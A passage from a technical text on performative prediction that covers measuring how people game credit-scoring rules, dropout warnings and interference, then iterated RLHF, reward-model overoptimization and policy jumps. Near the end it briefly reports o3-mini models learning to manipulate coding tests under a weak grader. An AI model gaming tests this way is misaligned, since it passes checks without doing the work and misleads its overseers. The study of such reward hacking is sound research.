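| Behavior | Estimated c (cents per action squared) | Extra actions per week |
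|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |

The estimated cost exceeds a billion for some behaviors, including the share of time a participant spent within half a kilometre of the research centre. This means the experiment found practically no response in those behaviors.

These estimates are the closest in this section to a measurement of ε. The parameters of a linear scoring rule are the weights it puts on each behavior, and the experiment varied those weights at random. If everyone has the same costs, adding 1 cent to the weight on calls made moves every person by 2.1 calls, so the distribution of calls also moves by 2.1. The sensitivity across the four behaviors in the table is 29, which is the response of the behavior that is easiest to change. This calculation relies on the quadratic cost formula.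 It also assumes that rewarding one behavior has no effect on the others, which would be false if someone texted a friend instead of calling.

Even a sensitivity of 29 says little about whether a lender's refits would converge. Suppose the lender predicts creditworthiness from one behavior, scaled so that natural behavior has variance 1 and equals creditworthiness exactly. If everyone responds to the rule by the same amount, refitting changes the rule's intercept but leaves its slope at 1, however large the response is. The trouble starts when some people respond more than others, because the behavior then becomes a noisy guide to creditworthiness. If the response per unit of slope has standard deviation s across people and is unrelated to their natural behavior, the refitted slope is

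wₖ₊₁ = 1/(1 + s²wₖ²).

With s = 1, a lender that starts from a slope of 1 and retrains repeatedly gets slopes of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, which settle at about 0.68. With s = 3, it gets 0.1, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and the slopes end up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.87. When the weight is high, people game the behavior and it stops being informative, so the lender cuts the weight. People then stop gaming the behavior, and it becomes informative again. Björkegren and colleagues also found in their own simulations that periodic retraining can converge slowly or not at all. The 2025 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports that the Kenyan participants differed substantially in how easily they could change their behavior, so a lender there couldn't assume a uniform response.

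The second part of the experiment tested complete scoring rules. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. It randomly either showed them the formula or kept it secret. Revealing the formula worsened the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points, 95% range roughly 11% to 35%). It worsened the performance of rules designed around the estimated costs by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points, 95% range roughly 1% to 18%). The 2020 version had put this second loss at about 8%.

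This part identifies the response to an announced rule. It also shows that the notation D(θ) is incomplete, because the same parameters produced different data depending on whether people could see them. A lender that estimates sensitivity while its model is secret can't rely on that estimate after a regulator makes it publish the formula or borrowers work the formula out.

Asking people how they would respond seems to be a poor substitute for an experiment. For seven behaviors used in the scoring rules, the highest cost estimated from hypothetical survey questions was about 1.5 times the lowest, while the highest cost estimated from the experiment was about 100 times the lowest. The survey was still of some use for designing rules. In the fitted model, publishing the formula raises the typical error in predicting income from $3.57 to $3.88 for a standard rule, from $3.58 to $3.64 for a rule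 based on survey costs, and from $3.58 to $3.59 for a rule based on experimental costs.

A lender can use the fitted costs to predict how people would respond to linear rules it has never used, as long as those rules reward behaviors from the experiment and the cost formula holds. Applying the estimates to real loans is harder. Average weekly payments were about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but they probably gave participants a stronger incentive than a loan would, because participants didn't have to repay them. On the other hand, each challenge lasted only a week, and borrowers who face the same rule for a year have more time to find easy ways around it.

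### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Some deployed models produce little measured response. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that predicts which students are at risk of dropping out, so that staff can offer them help. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of records from this system, using regression discontinuity to compare students whose predicted risk was just above or just below the threshold for a higher risk category.

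The system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. According to the study, it may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the analysis couldn't reliably rule out that it had no benefit. The study is therefore weak evidence of a response, though it doesn't show that there was none.

Small effects on graduation are hard to detect with this method. Suppose about 80% of students near the threshold graduate and a warning adds 3 percentage points. Fitting a line on each side doubles the standard error compared with a simple difference in averages, because the jump is estimated at the edge of the data. Detecting the effect with 80% probability would then require about 11,000 students on each side, all with scores close to the threshold.

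The comparison identifies the average effect of a risk label on individual students near the threshold, not the effect of the whole system. A teacher who reads the score rather than the label would treat students on either side almost identically, so any help they gave would produce no jump at the threshold. Students far from the threshold might also respond differently to a warning.

For a small update to the model, however, students near the threshold are the right group to study, because their labels are the ones that would change. If an update newly labelled 2% of students as high risk, and each label raised a student's chance of graduating by 3 percentage points, the overall graduation rate would rise by 0.06 percentage points. This calculation applies the reasoning behind the bound ε ≤ aL to labels instead of numerical predictions. It assumes that a label affects only the student who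 receives it.

The authors also argue that schools could target help just as efficiently using only information about students' schools and districts, because dropping out depends largely on a student's surroundings. If so, a warning about one student leaves most of the causes in place, and we would expect a weak response. The result may not carry over to a system whose warnings automatically trigger more money or staff.

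### When people affect one another

All these studies assume that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, as it does when drivers share the same roads. Statisticians call such effects interference. In a simple model of it, a person's outcome is

baseline + τ × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + κ × (share of the population treated).

Comparing treated and untreated people in the same population gives τ, but treating everyone changes the average outcome by τ + κ. An experiment on a few people therefore understates the effect of full deployment when κ has the same sign as τ, and overstates it when the signs differ.

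The Kenyan experiment probably understates the response for texts received. A participant who earns money for each text has to persuade friends to send them, and those friends usually earn nothing. If a lender rewarded all its borrowers this way, two of them could text each other and both would gain. Paying one person might add 27 texts a week, while paying everyone might add 40 or 50 per person.

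A school with a fixed number of tutors could produce the opposite error. Suppose half the students near the threshold receive a warning. Each warning raises that student's chance of graduating by 2 percentage points, but the tutors then have less time for the other half, whose chances fall by 2 points. Regression discontinuity would measure an effect of 4 points even though the school's graduation rate hadn't changed. In the formula, τ is 4 and κ is −4. If the warnings instead led the school to hire a counsellor who helped everyone equally, the measured effect would be zero even though the graduation rate had risen.

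Whether retraining converges depends on τ + κ, because a new model normally applies to everyone. Suppose that raising one borrower's forecast by a unit adds 0.6 to that borrower's arrears, and that raising everyone's forecast by a unit also leads rival lenders to raise their rates, which adds another 0.5. An experiment on individual borrowers would measure a slope of 0.6, which implies that retraining converges, but the actual slope is 1.1, so it diverges.

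To measure both parts, the bank could randomise by town instead of by borrower, using the new model for no borrowers in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. Comparing treated and untreated borrowers within the half-treated towns gives τ, and comparing fully treated towns with untreated ones gives τ + κ. This works if borrowers and lenders in one town don't affect those in another. A rival lender that sets a single national interest rate would violate this condition.

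Randomising by town also makes the estimate much less precise, because people in the same town have similar outcomes for reasons unrelated to the model. With n borrowers per town and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as with independent borrowers. For 100 towns with 200 borrowers each and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is about 11, so the 20,000 borrowers provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

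## Deploying several models to learn the response

A bank can learn how its borrowers respond by deploying several models, in turn or in different towns, and comparing the records. Most methods for choosing these models are designed to find the performative optimum, the model with the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces. Finding it without trying every model requires predicting how the data would change, so many of these methods also estimate D(θ) or its slope.

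### Differences between nearby models

Performative gradient descent, which Zachary Izzo, Lexing Ying and James Zou introduced in 2021, changes the model in small steps that reduce its loss after deployment. In the arrears example with a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 1 produces mean arrears of 1.5. If arrears stayed fixed, raising the forecast would reduce the average loss at a rate of 0.5 per unit. But a higher forecast also raises arrears, which increases the loss at a rate of 0.25, so the net reduction is 0.25 per unit. The bank can compute the first rate from its current records but needs the slope of the response to compute the second.

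The method estimates this slope with finite differences, dividing the change in mean arrears between recent models by the change in the forecast. If there are several parameters, it uses least squares over several recent models.

Small steps give noisy slopes, as in any comparison of nearby models. The direction of the steps matters too, because gradient descent often moves in nearly the same direction several times in a row. Suppose the bank has tested two models, each one unit from the same starting model, in directions 10 degrees apart. It can estimate the response along those directions well, but the standard error for the direction at right angles to the first is nearly six times what it would be if the two steps had been perpendicular. A bank that wants to know the response in every direction should therefore plan its deployments instead of relying on the path that training takes.

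### Fitting a linear response

John Miller, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic proposed a method with planned deployments in 2021. It applies to location-scale families, in which deploying a model shifts and stretches a fixed distribution by amounts that are linear in θ. In the simplest case, the location family, the distribution only shifts:

z = z₀ + Mθ,

where z₀ is a draw from the data under θ = 0 and M is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the bank deploys randomly chosen models and regresses the data on their parameters to estimate M. In the second, it takes records collected under θ = 0, shifts them by the estimated Mθ, and searches on a computer for the θ with the lowest average loss on the shifted records.

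The first stage also gives an estimate of ε. Shifting every record by M(θ − θ′) turns D(θ′) into D(θ), and no other way of moving the data has a smaller average distance, because the mean has to move that far. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions is therefore the length of M(θ − θ′), and ε is the operator norm of M, the greatest length M can give a vector of length 1. If deployment also changes the spread of the data, this norm is only a lower bound on ε.

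Suppose each borrower has a credit card and a car loan, and the bank forecasts average arrears on each. The bank deploys four pairs of forecasts, with 1,000 borrowers under each pair.

| Card forecast | Car-loan forecast | Mean card arrears | Mean car-loan arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 2.27 |

Raising the card forecast from 0 to 1 raises card arrears by 0.46 when the car-loan forecast is 0 and by 0.54 when it is 1. The regression averages the two, giving a slope of 0.5. Doing the same for the other three effects gives

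card arrears = 1 + 0.5θ₁ + 0.1θ₂

car-loan arrears = 1 + 0.9θ₁ + 0.4θ₂.

The largest effect comes from raising the card forecast by 0.93 and the car-loan forecast by 0.36, a change of length 1. This moves mean arrears by 0.50 and 0.98, a distance of 1.10, so the estimate of ε is 1.10. Changing one forecast at a time would have given ratios of only 1.03 and 0.41. If individual arrears have variance 1 and independent errors, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06.

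With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the bank can conclude that the theorem's convergence condition fails. But the fitted equations imply that retraining still converges. An error of length 1 in the worst direction grows to 1.10 after one round, then shrinks to 0.91 and 0.70. In the long run, each round multiplies the error by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, 0.75 ± 0.10. Fitting the map can therefore show that retraining converges even when ε is too large for the theorem, provided the response is linear. In this case, the bank would be extrapolating, because the forecasts would settle at about 3.3 and 6.7 and it tested no forecasts above 1.

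The number of distinct models matters as much as the number of records. As Xue and Sun (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, a few deployments determine M only in the directions the bank tested. If the bank had deployed only the first two pairs of forecasts, its records would have been consistent with any effect of the car-loan forecast.

With enough deployments, high dimension reduces the regression's accuracy far less than that of a direct estimate of the Wasserstein distance. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, prove that the error in M shrinks at least as fast as the square root of (d₁ + d₂)/n, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of parameters and data features and n is the number of records. However, noise tends to inflate the norm. With ten parameters, ten features and 1,000 records, each collected under its own randomly drawn model,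 the bank would typically estimate ε at nearly 0.2 even if nobody responded. It could avoid this bias by splitting the records, as with the lower bound on the Wasserstein distance.

### Plug-in optimization and misspecification

Lin and Zrnic extend the two-stage idea to any parametric family of distribution maps. Their method, plug-in performative optimization, has three steps.

1. Deploy models drawn at random from a spread-out distribution and collect data under each.
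2. Choose a family of possible maps and fit its parameters to these data.
3. Find the model with the lowest average loss under the fitted map, without further deployments.

The true map does not have to belong to the family. The chosen model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most twice the sum of a misspecification error and a statistical error. The misspecification error is the largest error, over all models, that the best map in the family makes in predicting a model's loss, and it remains even with unlimited data. The statistical error comes from fitting that map with finite data. For many families, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

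Methods that assume no such family avoid misspecification but can need far more data. The bound on the excess loss of an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, halving this bound takes about 2,000 times as many records, compared with four times as many for an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

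Lin and Zrnic illustrate misspecification with a forecast θ between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no event. Suppose the event's true probability is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², but the bank fits a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. With forecasts spread evenly over the range and unlimited data, it finds b = 0.175 and chooses a forecast of 0.635. The true optimum is 0.634, and using the wrong family adds less than a millionth to the loss, far below the general bound of 0.05.

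The same fit is much worse as an estimate of sensitivity. The sensitivity ε is the steepest slope of the true response, which is 0.3 at θ = 1, so the fitted slope of 0.175 understates it by more than 40%. A map can therefore be accurate enough for choosing a model, which depends on the predicted losses, but not for checking a convergence condition, which depends on ε.

Leaving out a parameter can cause a larger error. If the bank in the two-loan example assumed that borrowers respond only to the car-loan forecast, it would estimate ε at 0.41 instead of 1.10 and wrongly conclude that its condition holds. A small group of unusual borrowers can also raise ε. If 5% of borrowers change their arrears by 20 units per unit of forecast, they can add 1 to ε, even though the fitted map is right about the other 95%.

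Lin and Zrnic tested their method only on simulated responses. In one experiment, the data shifted linearly with the model, with or without an added quadratic term that the fitted family left out. The models had five or ten parameters, and the algorithms used up to 50,000 samples. The excess loss of the plug-in method fell quickly in both cases, approaching zero without the quadratic term but levelling off with it. Performative gradient descent and a method that used no information about the response improved slowly, while a form of ordinary retraining soon settled on a worse model.

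In a second experiment, simulated people changed their features to improve their scores, and the fitted family assumed quadratic costs. The plug-in method again produced a slightly worse model when the true costs were not quadratic. Lin and Zrnic couldn't include performative gradient descent because it requires a probability density, which the simulated data didn't have.

### People who choose among a few actions

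Economic theory can supply a family of maps without fixing the shape of the whole response. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) assume that people respond to a model by choosing among finitely many actions. Once someone has chosen an action, the distribution of their data no longer depends on the model. A new model therefore changes the data only by changing how many people choose each action.

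Their main example is a labor-market model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. An employer hires everyone who scores above a threshold θ on a test. Workers can pay to acquire a skill that raises their chance of passing, and the cost varies from person to person. A worker acquires the skill if it costs less than the wage multiplied by the increase in their chance of being hired.

Suppose the wage is 10 and the threshold is θ. A skilled worker passes with probability 1 − θ², and an unskilled one passes with probability (1 − θ)². The incentive to invest is then 20θ(1 − θ), which is 3.2 at a threshold of 0.2 and 5 at a threshold of 0.5. If 30% of workers invest at the first threshold and 45% at the second, the employer learns that 30% have costs below 3.2 and 45% have costs below 5. Each further threshold can add another point to the cumulative distribution of costs. The employer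 can also check the theory with a threshold of 0.8, which gives the same incentive as 0.2, so 30% should invest there too.

The curve also gives a lower bound on the sensitivity ε. If the data are the test scores, the distributions for skilled and unskilled workers are 1/3 apart in Wasserstein-1 distance, so moving 15% of workers from one group to the other shifts the score distribution by 0.05. Dividing by the threshold change of 0.3 shows that ε is at least 0.17. For an upper bound, suppose that any interval of costs of width w contains at most a fraction 0.1w of workers. The incentive changes by at most 20 per unit of threshold, so the share who invest changes by at most 2 per unit. Multiplying by the distance of 1/3 shows that ε is at most 0.67.

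Bracale and colleagues estimate the cost distribution without assuming a formula for it, whereas the Kenyan experiment assumed quadratic costs. They also prove that an error in the assumed benefit of each action does no harm if the share of people who choose an action still rises with its assumed advantage over the others, because the fitted costs then compensate for the error. Their numerical experiments simulate workers using the Coate–Loury model. The approach would fail if workers learned to pass the test without acquiring the skill, because a new threshold would then change the scores of people within each group.

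### Confidence intervals for a fitted map

In the two-loan example, the margin around ε relied on a simple regression. The *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* covers other parametric families. It proves that, under its conditions, both the fitted parameters of the map and the plug-in optimum calculated from them are approximately normal in large samples. It also gives an estimator with the smallest variance attainable under those conditions. A bank can convert an interval for the parameters into one for ε if ε is a smooth function of those parameters.

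Such an interval describes the best map in the chosen family, which may not be the true map. In the yes-or-no example, a million records would give an interval of about 0.175 ± 0.002. The true sensitivity of 0.3 is far outside it, and more data would only narrow the interval.

The same paper gives a variance formula for repeated retraining. With one parameter, each refit's variance is the variance from its own sample plus the previous refit's variance times the square of the retraining slope. With a slope of 0.6, errors carried over from earlier rounds eventually make the standard error 1.25 times as large as it would be from sampling alone. With a slope of 0.95, it becomes 3.2 times as large, so a bank near the threshold has less certain estimates of where retraining will end up. The theorem assumes that the contraction factor is below 1, so these intervals can't be used to test whether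 it is.

### Choosing a model when the fitted map may be wrong

A bank that doubts its fitted map can choose a model that does reasonably well under a range of maps. Xue and Sun consider every map whose predicted distribution for each model is within a set Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the fitted map's prediction. They choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss over these maps. In practice, they can find it by minimising the average of exp(αℓ), where ℓ is the loss and a larger α protects against larger errors in the map. This puts extra weight on the records with the highest losses.

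If the true map is within the allowed distance, the worst-case loss is a guaranteed upper limit on the chosen model's loss after deployment. Choosing that distance is difficult because a fixed distance gives less protection against errors in the slope the further the bank extrapolates. For normal distributions with variance 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the mean to be wrong by up to 0.2. If the bank knows the mean arrears under one model, this covers a slope error of up to 0.2 for a model one unit away, but only 0.05 for a model four units away.

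Xue and Sun ran two experiments with real credit records but simulated responses. In the first, the fitted map assumed that borrowers responded with a strength of 0.5, while the true strength could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the second, past deployments had revealed how only two of the nine features responded, and the researchers treated the other seven as unresponsive. The robust choice reduced the worst-case loss when the map could be badly wrong, but the plug-in choice was better when the map was correct.

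A third experiment used synthetic data with a majority and a minority group. The robust method narrowed the gap between their losses but raised the average loss. Differences between groups can also affect whether retraining converges. If 90% of borrowers respond with a slope of 0.3 and the rest with a slope of 2, the average slope is 0.47 and retraining one shared forecast converges, but retraining a separate forecast for the smaller group would diverge.

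A robust choice limits the loss from a wrong map, but it doesn't reveal the true ε or whether later refits will converge.

### Whether the bank needs an estimate at all

Some recent algorithms find a form of stability without assuming any limit on how strongly or abruptly people respond. They produce a mixture, a set of models from which the bank picks at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

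In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo obtain such mixtures from no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero over many rounds, even if each round's data depend on the model it has just chosen. They prove that choosing at random among the algorithm's T models gives a mixture that is stable up to the average regret. The bank can use this method even if it collects only one record per deployment.

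In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 otherwise. If the bank starts from 0 and refits to all of its past data instead of only the latest, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. About half the outcomes are 0 and the rest are 1, so a fixed forecast near 0.5 does best on the combined data. The mixture of deployed models becomes stable even though no single stable model exists.

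*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* uses a cutting-plane algorithm to reduce the number of deployments, which can be very large. At each step, the algorithm deploys a model from inside the region it is still searching, estimates the average loss gradient from a batch of records, and discards the part of the region on the side the gradient points toward. After enough cuts, it calculates how often to use each deployed model without needing more data.

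The table below compares the guarantees for a ten-parameter model whose parameter vector and loss gradients each have length at most 1. The gap is the most by which a single model could improve on the mixture's average loss. The strongly convex case has γ = 1, and c is an unspecified constant from the cutting-plane theorem.

| Method and loss | Deployments for a gap of 0.01 | Deployments for a gap of 0.0001 |
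|---|---|---|
| No-regret, convex | 90,000 | 900 million |
| No-regret, strongly convex | 340 | 60,000 |
| Cutting-plane, convex | 69c | 115c |

The paper also proves that when the required gap is small, no algorithm can guarantee a stable mixture for every map with substantially fewer deployments than the cutting-plane method. But to save deployments, the method needs many more records from each one. For a gap of 0.01, the constants in the proof imply more than 20 million records per deployment with a convex loss, or roughly 10,000 with a strongly convex one.

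Both papers prove theorems and report no tests on real people. Their guarantees require a convex loss and a bounded set of models. The cutting-plane paper gives a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 0.25. Neural network losses are generally non-convex.

A mixture can also count as stable when its forecasts do not fit the borrowers who receive them. Suppose the slope in the arrears example is 1.2 and forecasts are restricted to the range from 0 to 10. The bank gives half its borrowers a forecast of 0 and half a forecast of 10, so their mean arrears are 1 and 13, and the average loss is 3. The best single forecast for the combined records is 7, which would have an average loss of 18.5 on those records, so the mixture counts as stable. But if the bank refitted each forecast to its own borrowers, it would raise the 0 to 1, and would raise the 10 to 13 if the range allowed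 it.

The cutting-plane algorithm can guarantee a stricter kind of stability that rules out this mixture. In this example, only a forecast of 10 for everyone, with mean arrears of 13, meets the stricter condition exactly. Ordinary retraining from 0 also ends at 10, because the limit stops the forecasts from growing further. The solution is stable only because of that limit, so a bank that wants to know whether its forecasts would otherwise keep growing still needs to measure the response.

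Stable mixtures need not have a low loss either, and picking models at random raises the same legal objection as adding noise to forecasts. The bank could replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters of its models. The cutting-plane paper proves that this average is stable if the mixture meets the stricter condition, the loss satisfies the usual assumptions, and εβ/γ is at most 1. The bank needs an upper bound on ε to rely on that result.

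## How strongly the policy and the reward model respond to each other

In iterated RLHF, developers train the policy, collect new comparisons and refit the reward model several times. A change in the reward model's parameters φ changes what the trained policy writes, which in turn changes the φ that developers fit next. In the convergence theorem, ε limits how far the data move when φ changes, and β/γ limits how far the fitted φ moves when the data change.

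A small example shows how the two combine. Let y be an answer's length, in hundreds of words above the reference model's average, and suppose that y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. People value an answer at 2y − y²/2, so the value rises with length until y = 2 and then falls. The reward model is a straight line with slope φ, and for simplicity developers fit it to people's valuations instead of comparisons.

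- Training the policy to its optimum, with a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the reference model, shifts its average length to φ/λ and leaves the spread unchanged.
- Refitting the line to the answers of a policy with average length m gives a slope of 2 − m.

Raising φ by one unit therefore adds 1/λ to the average length, and each extra unit of length lowers the refitted slope by 1. A full round turns φ into 2 − φ/λ. The loop gain, the factor by which one round multiplies a small change in the reward model, is −1/λ.

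| Refit | Slope with λ = 2 | Slope with λ = 1 | Slope with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 1.375 | 2 | 3.60 |

With λ = 2, the slope settles at about 1.33. With λ = 1, the reward model alternates forever between favoring long answers and ignoring length, and with λ = 0.8 the swings grow. These developers can weaken the first response by raising λ, whereas a bank can't choose how strongly its borrowers react.

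### A population that developers can rerun

In the first response of RLHF, the "population" that reacts to the model is a training algorithm, which developers can rerun at will, whereas a bank can't put the same borrowers through the same year twice under two different models. Developers can train one policy against φ and another against a slightly different φ′, using the same prompts and the same starting point, and compare the outputs. Outside events such as a recession don't distort the comparison, and neither run affects the other. The main difficulty is that policy training is random, so two runs with the same reward model also differ. Developers would need several runs with each reward model to separate the response from this variation.

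The second response is harder to repeat. Developers can refit a reward model as often as they like, but people have to judge each new policy's outputs. These judges may raise their standards as the outputs improve, or start to reward a style they have seen often. The experiments below use a fixed model as the judge, so they don't capture these changes.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds with small language models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced human judges, and the researchers treated its scores as the true reward. In each round, the larger model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a fresh reward model and trained the policy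 for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. All four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single GPU, so one policy run at this scale takes less than nine hours and is practical to repeat.

The study examined overoptimization, where a policy's score under its reward model keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. In the first round, the true reward dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. When the researchers restarted the policy from the same starting point in each round, the true reward of the fourth-round policies stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between the fitted and true rewards narrowed from round to round. The gains levelled off after about three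 rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. One reason may be that the pooled data average over long-winded and brief policies. In the length example with λ = 1, pooling the answers from every round changes the slopes of the fitted line from 2, 0, 2, 0 to 2, 1, 1, 1.

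Pooling also makes the strength of the response harder to infer. By the fourth round, new comparisons make up only a quarter of the data, so the reward model would probably change less than in earlier rounds even if the policy were still responding strongly. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence that the loop gain is small. A narrowing gap between fitted and true rewards doesn't establish this either, because it measures how accurate the reward model is on the policy's outputs, not how far each refit moved the model.

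Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models trained so far. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither did better than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those of pooling the data.

The starting point mattered more. When each policy continued from the previous one instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds still didn't recover. When a policy continues from the last round, the distribution map's output depends on earlier reward models as well as the current one, so a single function D(φ), and hence a single ε, no longer describes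 the response. Restarting from the same model every round removes this dependence.

The study measures how far the distribution of the fitted reward model's scores is from that of the simulated judge's scores, which is easy to mistake for sensitivity. Every 300 training steps, the researchers used both to score the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions. They rescaled each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets. The MMD eventually rose in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round.

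Both sets of scores come from the same policy's answers, so this MMD measures the disagreement between two reward functions, not how far the answers would move under a different reward model. It can even miss disagreement, since it compares only the two distributions of scores. If the scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, the second reward model could rank every answer in reverse order and the MMD would still be 0.

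A sensitivity ratio would divide the difference between the outputs of policies trained on two reward models by the distance between those reward models. The average difference between the reward models' scores on a fixed set of answers would be a more informative measure of that distance than the difference between their parameters. Wolf and colleagues start each reward model with a randomly initialised output layer, so two of them could score answers almost identically and still have quite different parameters.

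### Whether a small change in reward can make the policy jump

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues conclude that the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that their own loop converges. They argue that small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the optimal policy, so the map from reward models to outputs is generally not ε-sensitive. They make this argument in a single paragraph and don't test it. It is compatible with their experiments, because retraining can work well even when the theorem's condition fails, and four rounds of improvement don't show that the reward models would eventually converge.

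*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the argument a mathematical basis for policies that maximise expected reward exactly, without a penalty. If each situation has a single best action, and that action stays uniquely best for all nearby reward functions, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. If two actions tie for best, the policy can jump. To prove that it can jump, Xu raises the long-run value of one tied action by an arbitrarily small amount and works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. The new reward function differs from the original by less than twice that amount, yet the policy must switch entirely to the raised action. A policy that chose among m tied actions with equal probability then moves (m − 1)/m of its probability to that action, which is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten.

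Near-ties are common in language models because many wordings of an answer are equally good. Away from a tie, a policy that always picks the best answer doesn't respond to small changes in reward. If the best answer leads by 0.1, changing every score by less than 0.05 can't change the choice. As in the arrears example, the response is flat almost everywhere with occasional jumps, so a test that makes one small change in reward would usually detect no response.

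The usual RLHF penalty smooths these steps. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. If the reward model scores A higher by a gap g, the optimal policy gives A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−g/λ)).

| Gap in score | A's share, no penalty | A's share, λ = 0.0001 | A's share, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 99.995% | 50.5% |
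| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 88.1% |

Xu proves a general limit for a closely related penalty, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. If no answer's score changes by more than δ, the probability of any set of answers changes by at most δ/(2λ). This limit treats a whole answer as one action. With many steps, it is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − d), where d is the discount applied to each later step's reward. The same calculation works for the usual RLHF penalty, because the reference model's probabilities cancel in a comparison of two policies trained from it. If the distances between outputs and the rate at which scores change with φ are both bounded, the limit also gives a finite ε.

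So the claim in Wolf and colleagues' appendix is too strong for a policy that reaches the optimum of the penalised objective. The difference may not matter much in practice, because they used λ = 0.0001. This puts the limit at 5,000 per unit of reward, so changing every score by as little as 0.0002 could in principle replace all of the policy's outputs. With λ = 0.05, the limit is 10. These numbers depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying both the scores and λ by ten leaves the policy unchanged.

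A real training run also stops well before any optimum. After 6,000 steps of PPO, a policy may have responded to a change in the reward model far less than the theorems allow, and policies from different runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the reward. The theorems show that large responses are possible, but measuring the response for a particular training procedure requires rerunning it with slightly different reward models.

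Xu also interprets published cases of abrupt changes in behavior as jumps of this kind, and reports perturbation experiments with several reward models as further support. In one of the published cases, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to manipulate the tests in coding tasks when a weak grader checked only whether the tests passed. They didn't cheat when a strong grader penalised manipulation. This illustrates well how much a reward function matters, but it is weak evidence of a jump. The two graders score cheating in opposite ways, and even a smooth map would produce very different policies from such different rewards. A series of ever smaller changes to the grader that kept producing equally large changes in behavior would be evidence of a jump.

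### How the refitted reward model depends on the policy

The second response, that of the reward model to the policy, can be zero. If a reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the same φ is the best fit whichever outputs people judge, as long as those outputs are varied enough to determine it. If the reward model is too simple to do this, the best φ depends on which outputs are common, so the policy affects the refit. In the length example, the best-fitting line has slope 2 for the reference model's answers and slope 0 for a policy whose answers average y = 2.

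Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this problem for developers who fit the reward model only once. Even with unlimited comparisons of the first policy's answers, the reward model is the best fit only for that policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model is no longer the best available for the policy's outputs, and the direction in which it pushes the policy is generally wrong too. On this account, overoptimization is an ordinary case of fitting a simplified model to one distribution and using it on another.

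Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive in three steps a formula for how the refitted reward model responds to a small change in the policy. Here ψ is the policy's parameters, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and ℓ(y; φ) is the reward model's loss on that answer. The refitted reward model, φ*(ψ), minimizes the average loss on the policy's answers plus any penalty on φ.

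1. At φ*, the average gradient of the loss, including the penalty, is zero.
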